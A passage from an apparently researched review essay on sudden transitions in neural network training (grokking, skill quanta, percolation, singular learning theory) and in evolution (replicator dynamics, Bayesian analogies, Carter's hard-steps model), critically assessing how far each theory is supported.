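The delay depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the size of a network's parameters. The training loss curve is L-shaped because any sufficiently large parameters can fit the data, while the test loss curve is U-shaped because only parameters of intermediate size generalise. A network that starts with large parameters therefore fits the training data at once, and then its parameters slowly shrink to the range where it generalises. Using this idea, they produced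 grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks.

Grokking may not explain jumps in language models, because it requires a stage in which the network has memorised its training data, and a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Grokking is more useful for showing that a network can make steady progress while its test score stays flat.

### Many small skills

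Why should learning go in steps at all? Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they are not mutually exclusive.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the *k*-th skill is useful in a share of cases proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, then a network with the first *n* skills has a loss of

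*L*<sub>n</sub> ≈ *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *c* *n*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss with every skill and *c* is a constant. With α = 1, a network that lacks all but the first 10 skills is missing the one it needs in about 6% of cases. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. Every step is sudden, but the total follows a smooth curve of the kind that developers see when they scale up language models.

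They tested this first on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. In each task, the network sees 100 random bits and has to say whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no clue to the answer, so partial progress is worthless. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, at an amount of data or network size that differed between tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated the experiment with 64 simpler tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

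This shows that a smooth curve can hide many jumps, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data. The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. A few tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. The team suggests that predicting most tokens takes many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp curve counts as one skill and a smooth curve as many. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

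They also tried to count the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the network would need to adjust to predict them better, assuming that similar adjustments indicate a shared skill. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing numbered lists. Given Pythia's loss curve, the theory predicts that group size should fall in proportion to rank raised to the power −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

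The original theory treats skills as independent, and later work has relaxed this. Minniti and colleagues argue that a network learns a skill sooner if more examples require it and if the skills the network already has make it easier to learn. As they expected, loss on a task that needed two skills fell in two separate drops. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. Its "domino" model, in which skills tend to be learned one after another, matches published results better on this point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quanta model to a shortage of text. Rereading the same text adds no new examples of rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on the amount of distinct text.

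### Skills that join up

A second explanation uses the mathematics of random networks, in which a giant cluster appears once nodes have more than one link on average. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as nodes and links two skills when the model can combine them. The model can do a task if all the skills it needs lie in the giant cluster. If the cluster contains a share *S* of all skills, the model succeeds at a task that needs five skills with a probability of about *S*<sup>5</sup>. This is about 0.02% with an average of 1.1 links per skill, 7% with 1.5, 32% with 2 and 74% with 3. The ability to do tasks that need more skills therefore appears later and rises more steeply.

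Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, using transformers trained on an invented language. The language had 900 things, 18,000 properties and ten classes, and a thing could have only the properties of its own class. The network saw only some of the valid pairs. If it has seen that both a man and a lawyer can walk, and that a man can be stoic, it might infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. In the theory, each pair it has seen links a thing to a property, and it can make such inferences across a class once the links join most of that class into one cluster.

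If links are placed at random, the cluster appears when their number reaches about the square root of the number of possible thing-property pairs. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so it needs about 400 links. The theory therefore predicts that if the number of properties quadruples, the network will need twice as much training before it starts to generalise.

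Lubana and colleagues' result matched the theory's prediction when they measured how often the network gave things valid properties, but not when they asked it to unscramble sentences. In the unscrambling task, four times as many properties took about eight times as much training, and they have no explanation for this. The theory also predicts only how the starting point moves, so someone with a single network can't use it to calculate when the jump will come.

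A stricter proposed definition of "emergent" in AI requires several tasks to improve non-linearly together, and the network to have learned some structure in the data that explains the improvement. A jump in a single test score would not count. The study's networks met this definition. They first learned grammar, then which things could take part in which actions, and then improved on narrower tasks that relied on both.

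### Accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains steps as switches between competing solutions. It describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. The learner prefers the family of solutions with the lowest value of

*F* = *nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss per example, and λ is a measure of complexity. λ is small when many nearby parameter settings work equally well, so that the solution doesn't need precise tuning.

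Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10, while an accurate one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, *F* is 569 for the crude solution and 745 for the accurate one, so the learner uses the crude one. With 10,000 examples, the values are 5,092 and 4,460, so it uses the accurate one. The switch comes at about 3,200 examples, and the odds go from ten to one against the accurate solution to ten to one in favour within about 50 examples. If the accurate solution had a λ of 410, the switch would come at about 43,000 examples and would still take only about 50 examples. In this theory, then, a larger complexity gap makes the change sharper relative to the amount of data.

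The theory predicts that training passes through stages and that λ changes between them. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. Points where the estimate levelled off marked the boundaries between stages, one of which was the formation of induction heads. This match supports the theory, but it is a correlation. A network in training also isn't an ideal learner, because it follows a single path and can stay with a crude solution after a better one becomes preferable.

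*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learned to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one before it. They began with uniform guesses, then relied on how common each token was, and then switched rapidly to the correct method, which uses pairs of tokens. The simpler solutions delayed the correct one. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other simple statistical models. They suggest that it can occur wherever a search for solutions takes both error and complexity into account. If so, these steps would be a feature of learning in general, not just of neural networks.

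### Which of these are phase transitions?

Researchers who see a steep curve often call it a phase transition without training networks of several sizes. For example, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Measures such as average word length changed abruptly early in training, although the loss did not. They reasonably propose the coherence of words as an order parameter, but because they trained only one size of model, we can't tell whether the change would be sharper in larger networks.

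Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the missing test on clock addition. They used the share of the addition table that the network trained on as the control parameter and the number of hours on the clock, *p*, as the measure of size. They trained the same small transformer 50 times for each combination of 13 values of *p* and 10 shares, then repeated the experiment near the suspected threshold with clocks of up to 397 hours.

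The order parameter measured how the network represented sums it hadn't trained on. Each sum produces a list of 128 numbers inside the network. In a disorganised network these lists vary in many directions, but in one that has learned the rule they vary mostly along a few. The order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio of the variation along the five main directions to the variation along all the others.

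The results support a phase transition in three ways:

- The rise in the order parameter became steeper as *p* grew.
- Physicists use a ratio called the Binder cumulant, which summarises how much a quantity varies between runs, to locate thresholds. Its curves for different sizes should cross at the transition. They crossed at training shares near 39% in the first experiment and 42% in the second.
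- Differences between the 50 copies were largest near the threshold, and this peak kept growing with *p*. In the second experiment, a formula with unlimited growth fitted the peaks far better than one in which they levelled off, by relative odds of about 4,000 to 1.

Bi and colleagues could not establish which kind of transition it was. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's theory of idealised two-layer networks predicts a first-order transition, in which the copies near the threshold should fall into two groups, one organised and one not. Bi and colleagues found only one group, although the Binder cumulant at the two largest sizes showed a possible sign of first-order behaviour.

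This is the best evidence here for a phase transition in a neural network, but I would not rely on it too heavily. The largest clock was only about 7.5 times the size of the smallest, and the 4,000-to-1 comparison rests on six sizes and one rival formula. The order parameter does not start from zero, though in physics it would. The network stayed the same size throughout, so much larger clocks might exceed its capacity. The transition also occurs as the share of the table used for training changes, whereas the well-known jump in grokking occurs over training time, and a sharp threshold in one doesn't imply a sharp threshold in the other.

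| Case | What varies | Does the change sharpen with size? | Coexistence or critical behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Training time | No sign of it: models of many sizes change in much the same window | Not tested |
| Simple abilities in Pythia | Training time and model size | Not tested; larger models learn earlier | Copies of one size differ, but some may only be late |
| Parity tasks | Data and network size | Not tested | Not tested |
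| Invented language | Training time | No sign of it: the curves shift but keep their shape | Not tested |
| Clock addition | Share of the table used for training | Yes, with the size of the clock | Growing variation between copies; no coexistence found |

The split in the Pythia entry between copies that succeed and copies that fail may not be coexistence. If each copy finds the right attention pattern after a random wait, at any moment some will have found it and others will not, even if all of them would eventually. To tell the difference, researchers could train the failed copies for much longer, or start a network with the ability and check whether it keeps the ability under conditions where copies that start untrained never acquire it.

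## Does one theory cover transitions in evolution and in machine learning?

No single theory yet covers transitions in both evolution and machine learning. Natural selection and one kind of learning follow the same equation, but the equation only describes how a population shifts among types that already exist. Broader theories meant to include the origin of life and of new kinds of individual rest on assumptions that nobody has tested.

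### One equation for selection and belief

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising how strongly to believe a hypothesis after seeing new evidence. Suppose that a fifth of the coins in a bag land heads 75% of the time, and the rest land heads 25% of the time. You draw a coin, toss it and see heads. The chance that you hold one of the heads-heavy coins was 20%, and is now

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%.

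Now suppose that 20% of a bacterial population is of type A and 80% of type B, and that A leaves three offspring for every one that B leaves. In the next generation, A's share is

0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%.

A second head, or a second generation, raises the figure to 69%, and a third raises it to 87%. The general rule for selection, called the replicator equation, is

*x*<sub>i</sub>′ = *x*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub>/*w̄*,

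where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of type *i*, *w*<sub>i</sub> is its fitness and *w̄* is the average fitness. It becomes Bayes' theorem if you replace shares with degrees of belief, and fitness with the probability that each hypothesis gave to the evidence.

Marc Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Cosma Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. The replicator equation is more general because it lets fitness depend on what else is in the population. For example, the replicators in Wu and Higgs's model of the origin of life copy faster when they are common. Bayesian updating has no such dependence, because a coin's chance of landing heads doesn't change with how many people think it is biased.

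The match also requires an infinite population and no mutation, as Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*. In a small population, chance can eliminate the better type, and nothing in Bayes' theorem corresponds to that.

Mutation does have a counterpart in a wider theory of inference, which covers things that change while you observe them, as Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017). If 1% of each type's offspring mutate into the other type, A's share levels off at about 98.5% instead of approaching 100%. You would get the same numbers for the coin if, after each toss, there were a 1% chance that somebody had swapped it for one of the other type.

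The list of types is fixed throughout. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and selection can't spread a type that the population doesn't contain. But a theory of major transitions has to explain how new types originate.

Iacovacci prefers to see each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control. The change in average fitness over one generation then has two parts:

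Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E[*wτ*]/*w̄*,

where Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness, *τ* is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a parent's offspring, and E is the average over all parents. In the bacterial example, selection adds 0.457 to an average fitness of 1.4, and mutation adds 0.003. But the formula is exact only if one organism's fitness doesn't depend on the others. This excludes the partnerships and groups behind most major transitions.

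The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank wrote in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) that the Bayesian analogy offered "little more than a match of labels". Frank later proposed a wider unification in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). It covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and the standard methods for training neural networks with one formula:

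Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

Here *θ* is whatever changes, such as a population's average traits or a network's parameters. The force *f* points in the direction of improvement, and *M* determines how far the system moves in response. The bias *b* covers other systematic pushes, such as a tendency to keep moving in the previous direction, and *ξ* is noise. In natural selection, *M* reflects how much the population's members vary, so a population of identical organisms can't respond. In simple gradient descent (moving every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss), *M* is a constant the programmer chooses.

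Frank's law unifies the methods and makes the differences between them easy to see. But he derives it from the Price equation, an accounting identity that holds for any change in any average. Because the law holds for every process, we can't use it to predict which ones will go through a transition.

### How evolution could learn

A neural network adjusts its connections to past examples, without foresight, but it copes with new examples that share regularities with the old. Biologists have usually assumed that selection can't prepare a lineage for conditions it has never met, because selection favours whatever works now. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) reply in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that the same objection would apply to learning.

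Their claim is about the connections between genes, which control when and how strongly each gene acts. Suppose that some environments favour long limbs and others short ones, but all favour limbs of equal length. Offspring with mismatched limbs do badly immediately, so selection strengthens the connections that make all four limbs grow in step. If a later environment favours limbs longer than any before, one mutation can lengthen all four together, and the lineage adapts faster. If the later environment instead favours long hind legs and short forelegs, the same connections slow adaptation down. The lineage has generalised from past environments, which helps when the new one also favours equal limbs and hinders when it doesn't.

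The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) makes a stronger claim, that gene networks evolve the way neural networks learn. Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues tested the analogy in *How evolution learns to generalise*. They found that noise in the environment and a fitness penalty for maintaining connections between genes can help evolved designs cope with new conditions. Machine-learning engineers similarly add noise to training data or penalise large parameters to stop networks from memorising the data.

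Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) extend the argument to ecosystems and transitions in individuality in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. They ask whether selection among lower-level units can build a larger unit that is well adapted to selection at a level that doesn't exist yet. Learning theory shows how this might be possible, but the case for transitions is much less developed than the case for gene networks. A later paper, *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), argues that gene networks, metabolism and ecosystems may also be able to adapt without natural selection. Selection might then serve partly to preserve adaptations that arose in another way.

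*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank 2026) draws on a more recent discovery from machine learning. A model's error on new cases rises as its number of parameters approaches the minimum needed to fit the training data exactly, but falls again in much larger models. Statisticians used to expect models with so many parameters to memorise their data and fail on new cases. One explanation for the fall is that simple, general solutions fill larger regions of the space of possible parameters, so training is more likely to end up in one.

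Frank concludes that organisms with more complex gene regulation should generalise better, so yeast should cope with unfamiliar conditions better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones. The explanation carries over to evolution fairly well, since random mutation also hits large targets more often than small ones. But Frank presents no data, and it is unclear how to count a genome's parameters or training examples. Those counts matter because an organism near the peak in error would do worse with a little more complexity.

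### Evolution as thermodynamics

The most ambitious attempt at a common theory is *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022), by Vanchurin, Wolf, Koonin and colleagues. They start from the paradox that Eigen's error threshold raises about how accurate copying began. They conclude that explaining the origin of life requires a broader theory than natural selection, and they propose a theory of learning. They define learning as any process in which a system, with or without a mind, gets better at predicting its surroundings, and they assume that every evolving system has a loss function that decreases as the system evolves.

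Their companion paper, *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022), turns this into a theory like thermodynamics. It separates the variables that learn, such as genes, from those that describe the environment, then matches quantities from the two fields.

**Loss and fitness.** An organism with loss *H* reproduces at a rate

*φ* = *e*<sup>−*H*/Θ</sup>,

so fitness is high when loss is low. Θ is the evolutionary temperature. If one organism's loss is lower than another's by 1, it reproduces 2.7 times as fast when Θ is 1, but only 1.1 times as fast when Θ is 10.

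A high evolutionary temperature means that chance plays a larger part in which organisms survive, much as heat makes particles move more randomly. Earlier theorists treated temperature as the inverse of population size, because chance matters more in small populations. Vanchurin and colleagues also count mutation and environmental change as sources of this randomness. At a very high temperature, a population loses its accumulated complexity, as it does when its mutation rate exceeds Eigen's threshold.

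Biologists could test a prediction from this part of the theory. If a population settles under one set of conditions and later under another, the logarithm of fitness should change by the same factor for every genotype, provided that the effect of each mutation doesn't depend on the others.

In physics, the chemical potential is the energy needed to add a particle. Similarly, the evolutionary potential *μ* is the change in loss needed to make one more gene available for adaptation. Vanchurin and colleagues note that conventional machine learning has no counterpart to the evolutionary potential.

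Physicists use the grand potential to analyze systems that exchange energy and particles with their surroundings. Under given conditions, the phase with the lower grand potential is stable, and two phases can coexist where their potentials are equal, as water and steam do at the boiling point. Vanchurin and colleagues describe the same matter in two ways, as a gas of independent molecules and as a gas of organisms. The molecules have the lower potential at high temperatures and the organisms have it at low temperatures, so in this model life begins at the temperature where the two potentials are equal.

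They give three conditions for such a transition:

1. Some variables must be effectively constant and the same in every part of the system. Stable molecules meet this condition, as do the essential genes that all members of a species share.
2. There must be adaptable variables, which all the parts have but whose values differ, so that learning has something to adjust.
3. There must be neutral variables that can become adaptable later. In bacteria and archaea, for example, about 10% of the genes in each genome are replaced rapidly and make little difference to fitness, but some of them may become useful.

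The equality of the two potentials is less informative than it looks. The potentials have the forms

Ω<sub>molecules</sub> ∝ *T*<sup>α</sup>*e*<sup>γ*M*/*T*</sup> and Ω<sub>organisms</sub> ∝ *μ*<sup>c</sup>*e*<sup>*b*Θ/*μ*</sup>,

where *T* is the physical temperature, *M* is the chemical potential and the other letters are constants. Vanchurin and colleagues then suggest relations between the physical and biological quantities that make *T*<sup>α</sup> equal to *e*<sup>*b*Θ/*μ*</sup>, and *e*<sup>γ*M*/*T*</sup> equal to *μ*<sup>c</sup>. The two potentials must then match, whatever happened on the early Earth. They say openly that they chose these relations as an illustration, and that their model of a gas of organisms is there "for the sole purpose of illustrating the way our formalism works". They also ask for validation with empirical data.

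The theory does poorly on the four tests for a phase transition. Evolutionary temperature could be a control parameter, but nobody has measured it for any system near the origin of life. The theory includes no order parameter that is zero for molecules and non-zero for organisms. Vanchurin and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the system is very large and that the two phases coexist.

They also classify the spread of each beneficial mutation as a small phase transition, although its curve doesn't get steeper in larger populations. They say only that the same scheme should apply in principle to the origins of eukaryotes and multicellular life. *Principles of Molecular Evolution* has since adopted their approach and praises its use of thermodynamic quantities, but concedes that the similarity between genetic adaptation and machine learning is "not obvious".

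### How evolution and training compare

| | Evolution by natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Shares of different types in a population | Parameters of one network |
| What drives the change | Differences in number of offspring | Differences in loss |
| Where the structure comes from | Mostly the environment | Mostly the training data |
| Sources of randomness | Mutation, small populations, changing surroundings | Starting values, order of the examples |
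| Behaviour in new conditions | Better when they share regularities with the past | Better when they share regularities with the training data |
| Direction of each change | Mutations arise whether or not they help | A gradient gives the helpful direction for every parameter |
| Goal | None, and organisms alter the environment that selects them | A loss that developers choose |
| New units and new forms of heredity | Yes, in the major transitions | None while a fixed network trains |
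| Evidence for jumps | Mostly differences between surviving lineages | Mostly test scores |

The similarities in the upper rows make organisms and language models what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-in" systems. The differences in the lower rows are the main obstacles to a common theory.

A gradient is a great advantage in training a neural network. In a network with a million parameters, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss about a thousandth as much as an equal step along the gradient, and half of all random steps increase the loss.

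The best reply is that learning doesn't require gradients. Genetic algorithms score a population of networks, keep the best ones and add random noise to their parameters to make the next generation. Midler and Vazquez (2026) write that these algorithms learn complex tasks about as well as backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients. This answers the point about gradients but not the one about goals, because a programmer still chooses how to score the networks.

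Vanchurin and colleagues would say that survival supplies a loss function. That works when the environment is stable and organisms don't affect one another. But if three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each becomes common in turn and then declines. The population can return to where it started, so no loss function that depends only on its make-up can fall throughout the cycle.

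*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient descent as selection that happens only once. The network's random starting values provide the variation, and training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. No new variation then builds on the result, whereas evolution keeps adding to structures that already work. A network trained only on a new task also tends to lose the old one.

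*Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) offers the best answer. It compares a transition in individuality to choosing a new model rather than adjusting an old one.

Bayesian statisticians score a model by its evidence, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all its settings. Suppose a simple model has two equally likely settings, which give the data probabilities of 40% and 20%. Its evidence is 30%. A more complex model has ten equally likely settings. One gives the data a probability of 90% and the other nine give it 10% each, so the model's evidence is 18%. The simple model scores higher, although the complex one has the best single setting.

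Czégel and colleagues show that average fitness plays the same part in evolution. Cells can group in many ways, and selection favors grouping if it raises their average fitness, with each arrangement weighted by how common it is, so one excellent arrangement among nine poor ones isn't enough. The transition is complete when a cell's fitness depends entirely on the body it belongs to.

Singular learning theory uses nearly the same score. Its quantity *F*, a network's loss plus a penalty for complexity, is approximately minus the logarithm of the evidence. So a network switching from a crude solution to an accurate one and cells beginning to live as a body could both be cases where one structure's evidence overtakes another's. This is the closest that any of these theories comes to a single account of transitions in both fields.

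The theory still has a large gap because Czégel and colleagues leave out how a group acquires heritable properties of its own, beyond the mix of its members, which is central to a transition in individuality. Their mathematics compares structures that already exist. In machine learning, developers usually supply the structure by designing a new network.

Researchers can test an AI model as often as they like, but they reconstruct most major transitions in evolution from the few lineages that are still alive. This is arguably a weakness in the evidence rather than in the idea of a single theory, and experiments can partly repair it. Biologists have watched yeast evolve clusters, and programmers have watched self-replicating programs take over pools of random code, so researchers could measure those changes in the same way as changes inside a neural network. The AI record is also skewed toward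 survivors, because developers rarely publish failed designs.

### Borrowed laws

Some researchers claim that AI already obeys laws of evolution. Deriving a law from assumptions about how a system works shows when the law should fail. Similarity in form doesn't show this, and it is common among unrelated systems.

Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things that are one step away from what exists now, such as the molecules that a single reaction could make from those already present. Each new thing brings others within reach. One version of the theory says that the number of things *M* grows at each step by

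Σ α<sup>i</sup> × (the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *M*),

summed over every group size *i* from 1 to *M*, where α is between 0 and 1 and makes larger combinations rarer. The sum equals (1 + α)<sup>*M*</sup> − 1. With α = 0.1 and ten things at the start, there are still fewer than 40 after six steps, but more than 600 after eight.

Marín (2025) applies this equation to language models in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*. The crucial step is the claim that attention is isomorphic to Kauffman's sum, which would mean that the two have the same mathematical structure. The main reason given is that attention weights, like α, lie between 0 and 1, but so do probabilities and many other quantities, so this doesn't establish a shared structure. Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, while Kauffman's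 sum counts combinations, and the paper doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

Marín also reports that abilities appeared in discrete steps in three language models. That would not favor this equation over the quanta model, random-network theories or singular learning theory, which all predict steps too.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of an AI system and measure the effect, and compared the results with the effects of mutations in living things. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 3–5% of mutations were beneficial. Spiro argues that the distribution of effects has the same overall shape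 in both, and that engineers find more improvements because they search deliberately.

The comparison is weak for several reasons:

- Measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the eight organisms. For the rest, Spiro generated artificial data from published summaries.
- The best match depends on the measure. By the shape of the distribution it is the fruit fly, and by the proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes it is a virus.
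- Spiro collected 140 experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795 from papers. None of the hand-collected ones showed an improvement, and Spiro explains that they were all removals of components. But the 13% figure is also for removals. If it includes the hand-collected cases, about 17% of the removals that the language model extracted were improvements, against none of those collected by hand.
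- Researchers usually remove a part to show that it was useful, so improvements from removal are poor evidence of a deliberate search for better designs.

Spiro concedes that the shape alone might reflect modularity, because deliberately damaging ordinary software also produces many small effects and a few very large ones. Spiro therefore puts more weight on this shape combined with two other patterns. The cumulative number of named AI architectures followed an S-curve from 2012 to 2024, and researchers invented 14 features, such as attention, at least three times each. But a cumulative count often looks like an S-curve after one busy period, and the inventions were not fully independent, because AI researchers read one another's papers. Spiro does make a risky prediction by fitting a curve that levels off at about 142 architectures, since the list already had 125 at the end of 2024.

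## Can a transition be predicted before it happens?

Transitions can be predicted in a few narrow cases. Biologists have measured warning signs in yeast populations before they collapsed, and one researcher has forecast when small language models would gain a particular skill. In both cases the researchers knew beforehand which change to expect. Others have tried to estimate how likely a transition is from the dates of past ones, but their answers depend mostly on assumptions they can't test with those dates.

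### Why improbable steps look evenly spaced

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. The pace of evolution and the life of a star have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence normally took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it normally took far less time, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, so on most planets it never evolves. We live on one of the exceptions because only those planets have observers.

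Carter proposed that intelligent life took so long to appear because it needs a few "hard" steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average and the planet is habitable for 6 billion. The chance of the step happening is then almost the same in every year, so if it does happen in time, any date is about as likely as any other.

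With *n* such steps, the history of a successful planet is like *n* points thrown at random onto a line of length *T*, the habitable period. The leftmost point is the first step, the next one is the second, and so on. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and no piece has any reason to be longer than the others, so the average gap is

*T*/(*n* + 1).

The *r*-th step therefore comes at *rT*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the time left after the last step also averages *T*/(*n* + 1). These averages don't depend on how difficult each step is. If one step were a thousand times less likely, a thousandth as many planets would succeed, but the average dates on those planets would be the same.

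The time left therefore gives an estimate of *n*. When Carter first wrote, about half of the Earth's habitable time seemed to have passed, which fits one step, or perhaps two. Later climate models suggested that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, so five-sixths of the habitable time has passed. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) revised the estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars. Six steps divide 6 billion years into seven gaps, which average about 860 million years each. Carter's candidates were the origins of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, animals and humans.

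But the spacing is even only on average. With six steps, 36% of gaps should be shorter than half the average and 13% longer than twice the average. Carter warned that the scatter in the dates is at least as large as the gaps. A seven-step version in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) fits the estimated dates poorly because the first three steps are too close together. Another researcher found that as many as 12 steps would be statistically acceptable.

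### How improbable were the steps?

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) fixes the number of steps and estimates how improbable each one was. In one version, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago and humans about now.

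Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every power of ten for the average wait, from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years. They then used Bayes' theorem to revise these weights, correcting for the fact that only successful planets have observers. This is how the weights changed:

| Chance that all three steps happen in time | Weight before the dates | Weight after the dates |
|---|---|---|
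| Less than 1% | 73% | 99.8% |
| Less than one in 10<sup>12</sup> | 49% | 94% |

The dates strengthened a conclusion that the starting assumptions already favoured, that intelligent life is rare. They count heavily against short waits, because steps with short waits would have happened sooner. But average waits of 100 billion and 100 trillion years predict the same dates on planets where intelligence evolved, so the dates can't be used to choose between them. The weight given to very long waits therefore depends on the longest average wait the researchers allow. If they capped it at about 40 billion years, a tenth of the weight would go to scenarios in which intelligence has a better than 10% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a cap that low is unreasonable, but nothing in the fossil record rules it out.

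The same problem affects the common argument that life must arise easily because it arose early on Earth. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that the early date may reflect a selection effect rather than the rate at which life arises. If several slow steps had to follow life's origin, only planets where life began early would have had time to produce observers.

Finding a second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would show that the step is not extremely rare. The result also depends on a disputed point about probability. Some philosophers hold that our own existence is evidence for theories that predict many observers. If they are right, fast rates become likely instead, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the same principle would also favour almost any theory in which the universe is full of people.

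### Steps that waited for oxygen

Carter assumed that evolution could have taken each step at any time. Mills and colleagues challenge this in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that there may have been no hard steps at all, and that each transition happened reasonably soon after the environment allowed it. Oxygen is their main example:

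| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the atmosphere reliably had that much |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | From about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | From about 400 million years ago |
| Industry based on fire | About 88% | At about the same time |

By these figures, people could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history, so our late appearance would not be surprising.

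Mills and colleagues also have to explain why transitions such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once, since repeated success is the usual sign that a step is easy. They suggest that some may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic compartments, but only three such species are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably not know about them. In other cases the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available niche, or changed the planet so that no other lineage could repeat the step, as when oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life began.

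Mills and colleagues propose using telescopes to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have disproved. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two steps required high oxygen and one of them also required animals on land. This made fast rates more likely, but chances below one in 10<sup>12</sup> still received over 60% of the weight. That figure again depends on the range of possible waiting times.

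The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop the hard-steps model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any particular step might have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks that if none of the steps were hard, it would be a coincidence that they are roughly evenly spaced, and another that the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left.

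The even spacing is weaker support for the hard-steps model than it seems. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 840 million years, with a standard deviation of 200 to 400 million. The gaps between hard steps would usually vary much more, and four gaps this similar would occur at most about one time in six. Some researchers have also used even spacing to decide which events count as hard steps, so it isn't independent evidence for the model. The match with the time remaining is a better argument, but it rests on a single number.

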